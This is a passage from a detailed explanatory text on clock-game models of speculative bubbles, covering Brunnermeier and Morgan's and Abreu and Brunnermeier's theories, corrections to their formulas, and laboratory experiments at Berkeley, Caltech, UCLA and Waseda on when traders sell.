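Here the right-hand side is 2, and M reaches it at a window of about 132 periods.

When moves are hidden, Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula suggests that players wait longer to sell as the window lengthens. The predicted delay is 47 periods at a window of 110 and 152 at a window of 130, and it grows without limit as the window approaches 132. If the window is too long, nobody should sell until the outside end date is near, much like the bubbles that professionals never burst. Brunnermeier and Morgan impose the cap because they instead expect a longer window to make players sell before their signals, but a player who hasn't received a signal has little to fear when everyone else plans to wait that long after receiving theirs.

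### Few players compared with many

We can compare this game with the bubble model by increasing the number of players while keeping the share of slots at one half. The window is 90 periods throughout.

| Players | Slots | Delay | Average time from turning point to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27.8 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 24.4 | 60.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 22.9 | 61.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 21.3 | 62.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 19.7 | 64.3 |
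| No limit | half | 19.5 | 64.5 |

The delay falls steadily towards the 19.5 periods of the bubble model. The difference between six players and a crowd is modest here and smaller still at a window of 50 (4.8 periods against 4.2). It becomes large near the upper limit, where six players wait 152 periods and a crowd waits 91 with a window of 130.

The 2008 working paper contradicts itself. Brunnermeier and Morgan write that delay is shorter in any finite game than in the limit, but in the next paragraph they explain why it is shorter in the limit. The formula supports the second claim, which the 2006 version proves by comparing the two series term by term.

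The integral form gives a shorter argument. With a finite number of players, the Kth signal among the others arrives a fraction K/I of the way through the window on average, but it may come earlier or later, whereas in a crowd it arrives at exactly that point. An exponential curve bends upwards, so its average over a spread of values is greater than its value at their mean. M(K, I, x) is therefore larger than its many-player counterpart, e^(κx), whether x is positive or negative. At x = 0.9, for example, the two are 1.591 and 1.568. A larger M raises the numerator of the fraction in the delay formula and lowers the denominator, and both changes lengthen the delay.

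In slides for a talk on the paper, Brunnermeier and Morgan explain the economic reason. Suppose a trader is still holding the asset when one more sale by someone else would end the game. In a crowd, signals arrive continuously, so another trader is certain to sell an instant later. With six players, the next sale may be many periods away, so waiting a moment longer is less risky.

Each player waits longer in a small group, but the game ends sooner on average, as the last column of the table shows. The third of six signals arrives three sevenths of the way through the window, at t₀ + 38.6. In a crowd, half the players have received their signals only by t₀ + 45, which is 6.4 periods later. That difference is larger than the extra 3.4 periods that each player in the small group waits.

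### Many traders with few sources of news

A market may have thousands of traders who get their news from a few sources. Brunnermeier and Morgan give the example of investors who read *The Wall Street Journal* and others who watch the television programme *Nightly Business Report*. Everyone who follows the same source gets the news at the same moment, but no single trader is large enough to affect the outcome.

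They model this as a crowd divided into I equal groups, with one signal for each group, and find a range of equilibria. With six groups, a crash after three have sold, and a window of 90 periods, any common delay between 8.5 and 22.9 periods is an equilibrium. These two limits are the delays for two and three slots in the table above.

The range exists because a trader knows exactly when her own group will sell. Until then, three of the other five groups would have to sell to end the game. Once her own group has sold, only two need to sell, so the risk jumps at that moment. If the growth rate lies between the risk just before the jump and the risk just after it, she wants to sell exactly when her group does. She gains nothing by selling earlier, and waiting longer would be too risky.

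The bubble model's delay of 19.5 periods lies inside this range, so having only a few news sources can make traders wait longer or shorter than they would if everyone heard separately. As the number of groups grows, the range narrows to the bubble model's single delay. When six players each make one decision for their whole holding, nobody can keep holding after her own group has sold, and only the longest delay, 22.9 periods, is an equilibrium.

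## Adding visible moves and public events

In the models so far, players could not see each other move. If every sale is visible, the first one makes everybody else try to sell immediately. An unexpected public event can have the same effect, but often doesn't.

### The first sale starts a rush

The six sellers from the first example again have a window of 50 periods and a turning point in period 130, but each can see when another sells. Until someone sells, the equilibrium delay is now about eight periods (the formula follows below). A hears in period 134 and sells in 142, at 17.1. B heard only one period before A's sale, and C, D, E and F have heard nothing, but all five try to sell as soon as they see it. Two of them, picked at random, also get 17.1, and the other three get the true value, 13.5. When sales were hidden, C could wait until the price reached 22.2.

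Brunnermeier and Morgan state in Lemma 1 that if the first player moves a fixed time after her signal, all the others move as soon as they see her move. A would not have sold before her message came, so her sale proves that the price is above the true value. The others also know how long she waited after the message, so they can infer that the turning point came at least 7.7 periods ago and that the price is at least 17 per cent above the true value. Everyone sees the sale, and sees that the others see it, so this is common knowledge.

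Five holders are now competing for two slots, and each wants to sell just before the others. Brunnermeier and Morgan compare this to Bertrand competition, in which shops selling identical goods undercut each other until the price equals cost. Here the lowest price a holder can ask for is the current one, so they all try to sell at that price immediately.

After A's sale in period 142, the five can't go on waiting as before, in a smaller clock game with two slots. Brunnermeier and Morgan explain why in the 2006 version of the paper. The game has a maximum length, which in the experiment is 200 periods after the turning point. Before the first sale, this didn't give the players an end date that all of them knew, because each had her own range of possible turning points. After the sale, they all know that the game will be over by period 342, so they can use backward induction from that date.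 Whoever plans to hold longest is sure to be too late, so she would rather sell a little earlier. The same then applies to whoever holds longest after that change, and so on back to period 142.

### The likeness to "dirty faces"

Brunnermeier and Morgan compare the rush to the "dirty faces" puzzle, which J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. It works like the muddy children puzzle. Late in the game, the first sale can turn mutual knowledge of the overpricing into common knowledge, as the father's announcement did for the children.

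The likeness is closest when everyone has already received a message. But C, D, E and F do not know that the turning point has come until A sells in period 142, so this first sale gives them the information as well as making it common knowledge.

### How long the first seller waits

Before anyone has sold, a holder who waits a little longer gains g, as usual. The risk is that one of the other I − 1 players sells first. If that happens, she joins the rush, in which I − 1 players compete for the remaining K − 1 slots. She misses out with probability (I − K)/(I − 1), which is 3/5 in a game with six players and three slots. At the best moment to sell,

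g = h₁ · (I − K)/(I − 1) · (expected share of the price lost).

The hazard rate h₁ is the chance that the first of the other players sells in the next instant. It equals the hazard rate of the hidden game with a single slot, λM/(M − 1), where M = M(1, I, λη). For a window of 90 periods, M is 1.1717 and h₁ is 6.82 per cent.

The expected loss also comes from the hidden game with K set to 1. If she and the first of the others heard at the same moment, the true value is on average a fraction E of the price on the day of her signal, where

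E = M(1, I, −(g − λ)η) / M(1, I, λη) = 0.8673 / 1.1717 = 0.740.

Solving for the delay gives

τ₁ = (1/g) · ln[ E · h₁ / (h₁ − g(I − 1)/(I − K)) ].

Substituting the numbers gives τ₁ = 50 · ln[0.740 × 0.0682 / (0.0682 − 0.0333)], or 18.5 periods. As a check, a crash at that moment would cost 48.8 per cent of the price on average, and 6.82 per cent × 3/5 × 48.8 per cent is 2 per cent, which equals the growth she earns by holding.

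### Two versions of the formula

The 2008 paper gives two inconsistent versions of this result. Equation 5 multiplies g by (I − 1)/(I − K), as above. Proposition 3, which is meant to be the same result in closed form, uses I/(I − K + 1) instead. For six players and three slots these factors are 5/3 and 3/2, and with a window of 90 they give delays of 18.5 and 13.9 periods. The 2006 version has the same mismatch between its equation 6 and Proposition 4. Both appendices insert the second factor without deriving it.

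The first factor follows from the argument. The second would be right if the first seller were still competing, so that all I players shared the K − 1 remaining slots. With three players and two slots, for example, two holders compete for one slot after the first sale, so each misses out with probability 1/2. The factor in Proposition 3 incorrectly gives 2/3.

The corrected closed form is

τ₁ = (1/g) · ln[ λ·M(1, I, −(g − λ)η) / (G − (G − λ)·M(1, I, λη)) ], with G = g(I − 1)/(I − K).

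Two of Brunnermeier and Morgan's numbers rest on the wrong factor. One is the delay of 14 periods that they predict for the sessions with visible sales. The other is the window at which visible and hidden delays are equal, which they put at 59.8 periods and which should be about 76. Their conclusion that neither delay is always the longer one still holds:

| Window | Delay, hidden sales | Delay, visible sales | Visible, with Proposition 3's factor |
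|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| 90 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.9 |
| 110 | 47 | 26.6 | 19.8 |
| 130 | 152 | 38.0 | 27.6 |

Visibility has two opposite effects on the delay. A holder is more likely to still be holding when the crash comes, because a single sale by someone else is enough to start the rush. But the crash also comes earlier, when the price has risen less above the true value, so she has less to lose. With a window of 50 periods, the smaller loss matters more, and she waits longer than she would if sales were hidden. If sales are hidden, the delay grows very fast at long windows because the hazard rate comes close to the growth rate. This doesn't happen with visible sales until the window reaches about 190 periods.

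The game ends sooner with visible sales, even when the first seller waits longer, because only one player has to reach the end of her delay instead of three. With a window of 50, the game lasts an average of 14.8 periods after the turning point when sales are visible and 26.2 when they are hidden. With a window of 90, the averages are 31.3 and 61.5. Visible sales therefore reduce what the players receive as a group. With the longer window, they receive an average of 1.46 times the true value when sales are visible, compared with 1.91 times when sales are hidden.

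### Why the delay vanishes in a crowd

In the hidden game, a large crowd waits almost as long as a small group, but this is no longer true when sales are visible. The next table keeps the window at 90 periods and the share of slots at one half.

| Players | Delay, hidden | Delay, visible | Turning point to end, hidden | Turning point to end, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
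| 4 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 60.4 | 46.8 |
| 6 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| 12 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 62.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 64.3 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 19.5 | 0 | 64.5 | 0 |

With more players, the first few signals come closer together. A holder who is about to sell can therefore expect somebody else to sell very soon, and the hazard rate h₁ grows without limit. Her gain from waiting stays at 2 per cent a period, and her chance of missing out in the rush settles near one half. In an infinite crowd, a trader who reached the end of any fixed delay without seeing a sale would know that she was the first to hear and that the next trader was only an instant behind. She would rather sell a moment earlier, however short the delay. The first trader therefore sells as soon as she hears, which ends the bubble at the moment it begins.

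Brunnermeier and Morgan say in their slides that the first player's delay falls as the number of players grows. The corrected factor produces a small exception at the top of the table, where a holder waits one period longer with four players and two slots than with two players and one slot. The first sale ends the two-player game, but in the four-player game a holder who is beaten to the first sale still has a one in three chance of a slot.

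The bubble model therefore depends heavily on sales being hidden, unless many traders share their sources of news. If a crowd gets its news from six sources and sales are visible, any delay from zero up to the delay in the six-player game is an equilibrium. A trader doesn't gain by holding on after her own group has sold, because the rush follows immediately, or by selling before her group does.

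In most real markets, sales are partly visible. Brunnermeier and Morgan don't solve these cases, but they suggest that the more easily players can see others move, the closer together in time they will move.

### Surprises and known dates

Traders who can't see each other sell could in principle all sell in response to a public event. As in the bubble model, the event has to be a surprise, because if traders knew the date in advance, each would try to sell just before it.

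Abreu and Brunnermeier add such surprises, which they call synchronizing events, to their model. To isolate the effect of timing, they assume that the events carry no information about the asset's value. The events occur at random, with the same small probability θ in every period. They also assume that only traders who have known about the bubble for at least τₑ periods notice the events, reasoning that people watch more carefully for signs of a crash the longer they have been worried.

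The equilibrium is no longer unique. If everyone ignores the events, the bubble lasts as long as before. Abreu and Brunnermeier study what they call a responsive equilibrium, in which each trader believes that all the others who notice an event will sell. This is the hardest case for a bubble to survive. Their Proposition 4 shows that only one such equilibrium exists. In it, each trader sells a fixed time τ** after her signal, or earlier if she notices an event.

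The sell-out condition gains a second term:

h · β + θ · (expected loss in a rush to sell) = g − r.

If an event comes while a trader is still holding, she sells along with everyone else who noticed it, and some of them will be too late. In the bubble model's earlier example, the window is 90 periods, half of the traders are needed to burst the bubble, and the interest rate is zero. Suppose traders start noticing events five periods after their signal, and an event comes once every 100 periods on average. The planned delay then falls from 19.5 periods to 14.3, and the bubble bursts 59.3 periods after the turning point even if no event comes.

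An event can burst the bubble only once at least half of the traders have known about the bubble for five periods, which happens at t₀ + 50. The bubble would burst anyway 9.3 periods later, and the chance of an event in that time is only about 9 per cent. In this example, most of the effect comes from traders selling earlier because an event might happen. If traders noticed events only after knowing about the bubble for 19.5 periods or more, events would make no difference, because the bubble would burst before enough traders were watching for them.

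### When a joint attack fails

Suppose the turning point is again period 130 and an event comes in period 170. By then 29 per cent of the traders have sold because their delay was over. Another 10 per cent, who heard long enough ago to notice the event but were still holding, sell in response to it. Together they make up 39 per cent, which is too few to move the price.

Because the bubble survived, the sellers learn that the turning point came after period 120. If it had come by then, at least half of the traders would have sold and the bubble would have burst. The sellers also know that the next traders in line, who heard just after period 165, don't plan to sell until just after 179. Unless another event comes, the bubble can't burst before then, so holding the asset carries no risk. All 39 per cent therefore buy back in, including those who sold before the event, and they sell again together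 in period 179.

A failed attack strengthens a bubble in the sense that nobody is out of the market for nine periods, whereas more than a quarter of the traders were out shortly before. But it does not postpone the final crash. Without a successful event, the bubble bursts at t₀ + 59.3, in period 189, whether or not an attack has failed earlier.

If the event had come in period 183 instead, 43 per cent would already have sold and another 10 per cent would have tried to. Only 7 per cent more could have sold at the full price, so about two thirds of those rushing to sell would have got it.

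Abreu and Brunnermeier set the transaction cost to zero in this part of the model to keep the calculation manageable. With a large enough cost, some traders who had sold would presumably not buy back.

### Which events count

The theory doesn't predict which events traders will respond to. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that the possible events are unlimited, from economic statistics to the weather, and that choosing among them is itself a coordination problem. Traders may follow one kind of news for years and then switch to another. In the 1980s, American stock prices reacted to trade figures. By the late 1990s, they reacted instead to statements by Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. This reminds Abreu and Brunnermeier of Keynes's comparison of professional investment to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose.

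This makes the model hard to refute. It is consistent with a crash after a minor piece of news, and also with no reaction to a similar piece of news a year earlier. Its firmer prediction is that the reaction can be far out of proportion to the information the news contains about the asset.

### Price drops that crash or rebound

Traders probably notice sudden price falls more than any other event. Abreu and Brunnermeier model these falls as changes of mood among the behavioural traders, who briefly hold the asset only at a discount. If the professionals don't burst the bubble then, the mood passes and the price returns to its old path.

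Every trader sees a price drop, but one who sells after it gets the lower price and has to buy back at the higher one if the bubble survives. Suppose the price drops by 5 per cent and a full crash would cost her 70 per cent. If she were sure to sell before the crash, selling would pay only when the chance of a crash was at least 5/70, or about 7 per cent.

Traders who learned of the bubble long ago think a crash is more likely, because they have reason to believe that many others know. Abreu and Brunnermeier's Proposition 5 describes an equilibrium in which traders who have known for longer than a cut-off time sell after a price drop and the others hold. If enough traders are past the cut-off, the drop becomes a crash. Otherwise, the price rebounds and everyone is back in the market for a while.

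The cut-off depends on what happened after earlier drops. A drop that did not cause a crash shows that the bubble is younger than many feared, so traders wait longer before they are willing to sell at the next one. If a second drop follows soon after the first, nobody sells. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that the second drop would be more likely to burst the bubble if traders had ignored the first.

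In this model, a larger drop should make traders less willing to follow, even though one might expect it to be more likely to cause a crash. The size of the drop affects only the cost of getting out and carries no information about the turning point.

### Public warnings

Governments and central banks sometimes warn that prices are too high, usually with little effect. *The Boy Who Cried Bubble* (Asako and Ueda, 2014) studies such warnings in a simple model of riding a bubble. A warning can stop the bubble if investors believe that warnings always come within a definite range of periods around the bubble's start. If a warning might come too early, no matter when the bubble started, it can't stop the bubble immediately.

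The reason seems to be the same as in Lemma 1. When investors know how far a warning can be from the start of the bubble, the warning's date sets a commonly known limit on the turning point, and backward induction can begin there. A warning that might come at any time sets no such limit. In an earlier version, Asako and Ueda find that if investors trust the government to warn only after a bubble has started, the crash may even come before the warning.

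Asako and Ueda find that when a warning fails to stop the bubble at once, a premature one can still shorten it and a late one can lengthen it. A late warning may lengthen the bubble because investors who have heard nothing for a long time conclude that it is still young. Asako and Ueda advise governments to reduce the chance of false alarms.

### When one early move sets off the rest

The two models give different results when a move or event comes early, when few players have received their signals. In Brunnermeier and Morgan's game, an early move still starts a rush, because uninformed players infer from it that the turning point has come. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, an event that comes too early fails to burst the bubble, because traders can't infer anything about the turning point from it and only those who already know about the bubble respond. An early move or event therefore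 works only if it is convincing evidence that the turning point has come, or if enough players are already prepared to act.

A move is weaker evidence of a signal if the player might have had another reason for it. A holder may sell by mistake, or because she needs cash. Someone without a signal who sees that sale has to consider that the turning point may not have come yet. If it hasn't, the true value is still rising, and those who stay in do better than those who follow the seller out.

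Whether to follow the first sale also depends on the cost of selling quickly. In the six-player game with a window of 90, the first sale shows that a crash would cut the price by at least 31 per cent. A holder who joins the rush has a 2 in 5 chance of avoiding that loss, so joining is worth at least 12 per cent of the price to her. If selling quickly costs more than joining is worth, as it might in a thin market, she should not sell.

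A rush after the first visible move also requires that some slots remain, but too few for all the remaining players, and that those who miss out suffer a loss. If one move ends the game, the others have already lost out and have nothing to rush for. If there is room for everybody, a player who sees the first move can keep waiting without fear of being left behind.

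## Testing clock games in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets when an asset becomes overpriced and when each trader finds out, which nobody knows exactly in a real market. The experimenter can then compare how long people wait to sell with the predicted delay. Brunnermeier and Morgan ran the first such test in 2003. Later experiments at Caltech, UCLA and Waseda University changed the rivals, the selling method and the signals.

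### How the Berkeley experiment worked

Brunnermeier and Morgan held 16 sessions with twelve students each, 192 in all. Each session had 45 rounds, except for one that had 35 because of a network fault. Before every round, the software divided the students into two groups of six. The rules were the same as in the six-seller example, and a period lasted about half a second. The students earned $15 on average.

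There were three treatments:

- In Baseline (six sessions), the messages arrived over a window of 90 periods and sales were hidden.
- In Compressed (six sessions), the window was 50 periods and sales were hidden.
- In Observable (four sessions), the window was 90 periods and a notice on the screen announced every sale.

Each of the last two treatments differs from Baseline in only one respect, so a difference in behaviour should be due to the window or to visibility.

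Brunnermeier and Morgan described the game to the students as trading in an asset because they thought an abstract version would take too long to learn. They acknowledge that this story may have affected the results. When a student's message arrived, her screen also showed the lowest and highest possible true value, so she didn't have to work out the range. Behaviour varied a lot in the early rounds, so they analysed only the last 25. They regrouped students to stop them from cooperating across rounds, for instance by all holding on for a very long time, and found no sign of such cooperation.

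Keeping sales hidden was difficult because students in pilot sessions listened for mouse clicks to find out when others were selling. Brunnermeier and Morgan considered playing loud music, but its tempo might have influenced the students. They also considered making everybody click in every period, but that would have slowed the game down. Instead, they had students sell by moving the pointer into a box on the screen without clicking. Because pointers sometimes strayed into the box by accident, they discarded sales made in the first ten periods of a round. In the Observable treatment, they dropped the whole round if the first sale came that early.

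### Predictions and results

The table gives averages for the last 25 rounds, in periods.

| | Baseline: predicted | Baseline: observed | Compressed: predicted | Compressed: observed | Observable: predicted | Observable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning point to end of round | 62 | 43.3 | 26 | 26.5 | 28 | 32.3 |
| Delay of first seller | 23 | 7.0 | 5 | 4.0 | 14 | 6.6 |
| Delay of second seller | 23 | 10.1 | 5 | 5.3 | – | – |
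| Delay of third seller | 23 | 12.3 | 5 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Gap between first and second sale | 13 | 23.5 | 7 | 18.6 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale | 13 | 15.5 | 7 | 8.7 | 1 | 1.9 |

Most of the directional predictions held. Students waited after their messages in every treatment, and all three sellers waited longer in Baseline than in Compressed. Rounds lasted longest in Baseline. When sales were visible, the second and third followed much sooner after the first. These differences are statistically significant even if each session counts as a single observation, although the difference between Compressed and Baseline in the gap between the first two sales is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

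One prediction about direction failed. The first seller should have waited longer in Baseline than in Observable, but the two delays were practically the same. (The corrected formula gives 18.5 periods for Observable instead of 14, which still exceeds the observed delay by far.)

The sizes of the differences are further from the predictions. Baseline sellers were predicted to wait 18 periods longer than Compressed sellers, but the observed differences are between 3 and 6 periods. Almost all of the error is in Baseline, where even the third seller waited only about half as long as predicted.

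The rush in Observable was also slower than predicted. The second sale came about two seconds after the first, although people can react to a visual signal in about a fifth of a second. Brunnermeier and Morgan think students hesitated because the first sale might have been a mistake, such as a slip of the pointer. Students had good reason to be careful, since in more than a tenth of the Observable rounds, three students sold before the turning point.

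With the longer window, the third message arrives 17.1 periods later on average, so Baseline rounds would last about 17 periods longer even if students waited equally long in both treatments. They lasted 16.8 periods longer, so the difference in round length doesn't show whether a longer window makes people wait longer. Testing that requires comparing the delays themselves.

### The waits that nobody saw

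Delays are hard to measure because a round ends with the third sale, before the other three students have sold. There is no record of how much longer they would have waited, so statisticians call their delays censored. Patient students are less likely to have sold by the end of the round, so the average delay over completed sales is too low.

Censoring also affects the comparison between treatments. When messages arrive close together, the order of sales depends more on how impatient students are and less on who heard first. The students who sell in Compressed are therefore more impatient on average than those who sell in Baseline, and their recorded delays would be shorter even if students planned the same waits in both treatments.

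Brunnermeier and Morgan correct for this with a Tobit model, which also uses the unfinished waits. If a student had waited 15 periods when the round ended, the model treats her planned wait as at least 15. It assumes that planned waits follow a bell curve around a common average, which it estimates at 17.3 periods for Baseline and 11.0 for Compressed. The Baseline estimate is much closer to the predicted 23 than the raw averages are, but the Compressed estimate is more than twice the predicted 5.

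Brunnermeier and Morgan report that the 6.3-period difference between the two estimates is significant at the 1 per cent level. But the standard errors they give are 5.3 and 7.5, and with errors that large, the difference could easily be chance. Either the standard errors or the test must be wrong, so the effect of the window on planned waits is less certain than it appears from the raw delays.

Kang (2010), in *Three Experimental Studies of Reward and Decision Making*, calls the correction circular because it assumes that the waits are centred on the equilibrium delay, which Kang thinks biases the estimate towards the theory. But the model estimates the centre from the data, and in Compressed the estimate moved away from the prediction. A better objection is that the model assumes the same average wait for all rounds, although students waited less in some rounds than in others.

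### Selling before the message

In theory, nobody sells before her message arrives unless she has seen someone else sell. Brunnermeier and Morgan report a 9 per cent probability of such an early sale in the two treatments with hidden sales. Across all three treatments, 29 per cent of first sellers sold early. Early sales help explain why the gap between the first two sales was so long when sales were hidden. They also lower the first seller's average delay, because each counts as a delay of zero.

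Students were more likely to sell early if the turning point came late. In Baseline, the probability rose by about 3 percentage points for every ten periods later the turning point came, and by about 7 points among first sellers. Students who waited for their message sold sooner after receiving it if the turning point came late. If it came 50 periods later, the first seller's delay was 3.6 periods shorter and the third seller's was 6.4 shorter. The effect was about a third as large in Compressed.

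In theory, the date should have no such effect, because the chance that the turning point comes next never changes. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that students had an aspiration level, a price at which they were content to sell.

### Playing against computers

Students at Berkeley who sold early may have been right to do so, because if their rivals were impatient, waiting the full 23 periods would usually have left them without a slot. The regrouping was also less random than intended. Kang found that after each round the software put the first six students to log back in into one group, so the quickest students may have played each other repeatedly.

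Kang therefore replaced the rivals with five computer players that always followed the equilibrium strategy. The participants, 38 at UCLA and 25 at Caltech, knew the computers' strategy was fixed but not what it was. The price grew by 4 per cent every quarter of a second, the turning point had a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring in each period, and the window was 60 periods long. With three slots for six players, the predicted delay is 21 periods.

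Everyone played 100 rounds, in alternating blocks of ten dynamic and ten static rounds. In a dynamic round, the participant watched the price rise and pressed a key to sell, as in the Berkeley Baseline. In a static round, she saw the date of her message and the whole price curve at once, and chose a selling date by moving a cursor along the curve. The theory predicts the same delay in both. In static rounds, every participant states her plan, including those who turn out to be too late, so censoring is no longer a problem. The cursor started at a random position each time. Kang excluded seven people who answered too fast or whose choices depended on where the cursor started.

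Participants sold too early in both static and dynamic rounds. Among those who sold in time, delays were about 2.8 periods longer in static rounds, a difference of only 0.7 seconds of playing time. If we include the static plans that came too late, the average planned delay was 19.2 periods and the median was 16.8.

That average is close to the predicted 21, but few participants followed the equilibrium rule. Kang's regression implies that someone whose message came in period 20 planned to wait about 35 periods, while someone whose message came in period 100 planned to wait about 11. Censoring therefore can't explain the effect of the date. Kang also found this effect in the Berkeley Baseline data, where the delay fell by 0.21 periods for each period later the message came. In Kang's own data, the figure for comparable sales was 0.19 to 0.20.

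Participants came closer to the equilibrium with experience. In static rounds, the average distance between a participant's delay and 21 periods fell from 18.6 in the first half of the experiment to 14.4 in the second. Early sales, which made up 9.3 per cent of all decisions, became much rarer. The effect of the date shrank by about a third at UCLA and a sixth at Caltech. In the Berkeley Baseline, delays were about three periods longer in the last 25 rounds than in the first 20. But learning was slow, and the effect of the date was still strong after 100 rounds.

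### When everyone hears at once

In all of these experiments, players received private messages at different times. The difference in timing is supposed to explain why a bubble can last, but testing this also requires a version in which everyone receives the message at the same time. Asako, Funaki and colleagues (2017) ran such a test with 210 students at Waseda University in Japan, in *(A)symmetric Information Bubbles*.

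The students played in groups of five with three slots. The price rose by 5 per cent a period, and the turning point had a 5 per cent chance of coming in each period. In the private version, three players received a message at the turning point and the other two received it either two or five periods later, depending on the session. No player knew whether she had received it early or late. In the public version, all five received the message at the turning point and learned the true value.

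When messages are public, backward induction should make everyone sell within two periods. Equilibrium delays can reach about four periods when messages are private and the lag is two, and about twelve when the lag is five.

To keep the sound of mouse clicks from revealing sales, Asako and colleagues made every student click in every period, whether she sold or not. One student still worked out the turning point by ear. Everybody usually clicked together, but at the turning point the three who had just received a message stopped to think and clicked later than the rest. From the third session on, the students used silent mice.

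In the first 14 rounds, students held the asset about 1.5 periods longer with public messages than with private ones, the opposite of the prediction. Students in one session then played another 24 rounds with public messages, and those in a second session played another 19 with private ones. The delay after a public message fell from around ten periods at the start to one or two by about the 25th round. The delay after a private message hardly changed, and in the extra rounds it was 1.4 periods longer than the delay after a public one.

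Asako and colleagues conclude that bubbles with public information come from inexperience, while bubbles with private information are an equilibrium and persist as players learn. The pattern fits that conclusion well, but the data for later rounds come from only one session of 30 students for each version.

Unsurprisingly, people needed practice to apply backward induction. Asako and colleagues cite an experiment by Moinas and Pouget (2013) in which three players could each in turn buy an overpriced asset to resell to the next. When the price had a known upper limit, the last buyer could sometimes tell that she was last, so in theory nobody should have bought the asset, but many players did.

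The Waseda experiment does not support the prediction that a longer window makes people wait longer. Delays were not reliably longer with a lag of five periods than with a lag of two. This doesn't contradict the model, which predicts only a maximum delay here, but it leaves the Berkeley comparison as the main evidence for the prediction.

### Why people sell too early

Some early sales were mistakes. Students moving the pointer by accident could explain part of the effect of the date at Berkeley, because a student who waits longer for her message has more time to do so. But early sales were more common in Kang's static rounds than in the dynamic rounds, even though static rounds involved only one decision and no pointer to keep still. This makes misunderstanding a more plausible explanation than clumsiness. Kang suggests that participants may have found it hard to accept that the turning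 point never becomes "due". Someone who thinks it must have come by now will sell without waiting for a message.

Impatient rivals can't be the whole explanation either, since the computers in Kang's experiment were not impatient. But participants did not know the computers' strategy, so they may have wrongly believed that the computers were impatient. Kang proposes repeating the experiment and telling participants the strategy.

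Even slight risk aversion would shorten delays considerably. A common model raises every payoff to a power slightly below one, which in the hidden game has the same effect as multiplying the growth rate by that power. With a power of 0.9, the predicted delay in the Berkeley Baseline falls from 22.9 periods to 16.1, just below the Tobit estimate. But in Compressed it falls from 4.8 to 3.7, which fits the second and third sellers worse, because they waited longer than a risk-neutral player should. This kind of risk aversion also predicts the same delay at every date, because multiplying all prices by the same factor doesn't change the choice. Risk aversion could explain the effect of the date only if people became more cautious as the stakes grew.

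The direct evidence on risk aversion is limited. Kang had separate measurements of it for 13 of the Caltech participants. The more risk-averse ones seemed to react more strongly to the date, but the correlation for gains became significant only after Kang left out one outlier. Asako and colleagues also measured risk attitudes, in a much larger group, and found no robust effect on delay.

Aspiration levels fit the early sales well, since the price may reach a student's target before her message arrives. But they don't fully explain when students sold. If everyone had a fixed target price, the delay would shrink by one period for each period later the message arrived. In Kang's static rounds, it shrank by only 0.3 periods.

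A slightly different rule fits better. In a questionnaire after the Berkeley sessions, most students wrote that they had waited for the price to rise by a certain amount after the message. If they meant a fixed number of units rather than a percentage, this rule alone would make the delay shorter when the message came later, because a high price gains more units per period than a low one. Waiting for a rise of 2 units takes 28 periods if the message comes in period 50, 12 if it comes in period 100 and 5 if it comes in period 150. Over that range, the delay falls by an average of 0.23 periods for each period that the message comes later, close to the 0.21 that Kang found in the Berkeley data. Brunnermeier and Morgan did not use the questionnaires in their analysis, so this explanation remains a guess.

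None of these explanations accounts for the difference between dynamic and static rounds, because the same people faced the same risks in both. Kang considers whether participants had too little time to think in dynamic rounds. The difference shrank with practice but didn't disappear. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because delays in dynamic rounds grew longer as the experiment went on, and a participant who sold early still had to wait for two computers to sell before the round ended.

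Kang's preferred explanation for the shorter delays in dynamic games is anxiety. In a dynamic round, every decision to wait leads to another decision a quarter of a second later, and selling ends the stress. Kang and Camerer later tested this idea by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress or excitement. They found that the shorter delays were associated with anxiety measured this way. This association doesn't show that anxiety caused the early sales, and skin conductance doesn't distinguish fear from excitement.

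*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* presents a model in which people learn from round to round and grow more anxious after receiving the message. The model can reproduce the short delays, the even shorter delays after late messages and the difference between dynamic and static play. But late messages shortened delays at least as much in Kang's static rounds, where participants had no moving price to watch. Anxiety about a running clock therefore plausibly explains the 0.7-second difference between dynamic and static rounds, but is unlikely to explain why delays were shorter after late messages.

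A running clock doesn't make people hurry in every game. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody buys, so a bidder who waits pays less but may lose the item. Kang cites a 1982 experiment in which bidders waited longer in the live auction than their sealed bids implied, perhaps because they enjoyed the suspense. Cox and James, in *Clocks and Trees*, found that bids in Dutch auctions came close to the risk-neutral equilibrium when players saw the game as a tree of separate decisions instead of a clock. But in centipede games, where two players take turns to seize a growing prize or pass it on, the clock brought play closer to the theory.

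*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) collects the evidence that a clock also improves decisions in ascending auctions. About half of the improvement over sealed bids appears even when the clock starts only after the bids are in, and showing bidders when their rivals drop out accounts for almost 40 per cent of the total effect. But the best rule in an ascending auction is simple. You stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. A clock may help people discover a rule like that. In a clock game, the best moment to sell depends on how long the others wait, and players can't learn that by watching the price rise.

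Kang proposed testing the anxiety explanation more directly by making participants anxious on purpose. If the explanation is right, inducing anxiety only in static rounds should shorten delays there and narrow the difference from dynamic play.

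## Testing the bubble model's assumptions and its record in markets

In the bubble model, traders wait a long time before selling, but the model assumes irrational buyers, a price that doesn't react to selling until the crash, and traders who know everything except one date. Later economists changed these assumptions. Others studied what professional investors did in real bubbles, where it is hard to tell whether a trader is timing the market, can't bet against it, or believes the price is right.

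### Replacing the irrational buyers

In the bubble model, behavioural traders buy at inflated prices, and their buying hides the professionals' sales. Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, presents a version in which all traders are rational and extra sales lower the price.

Araujo and Doblas-Madrid set out the mechanics in a benchmark that reproduces the basic case of the 2012 model. In each period:

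1. Every investor receives new money, and the amount grows by a factor G from one period to the next.
2. A random share θ of investors suddenly need cash and sell everything they own.
3. The others choose whether to buy or sell, and must place their orders before they see the price.
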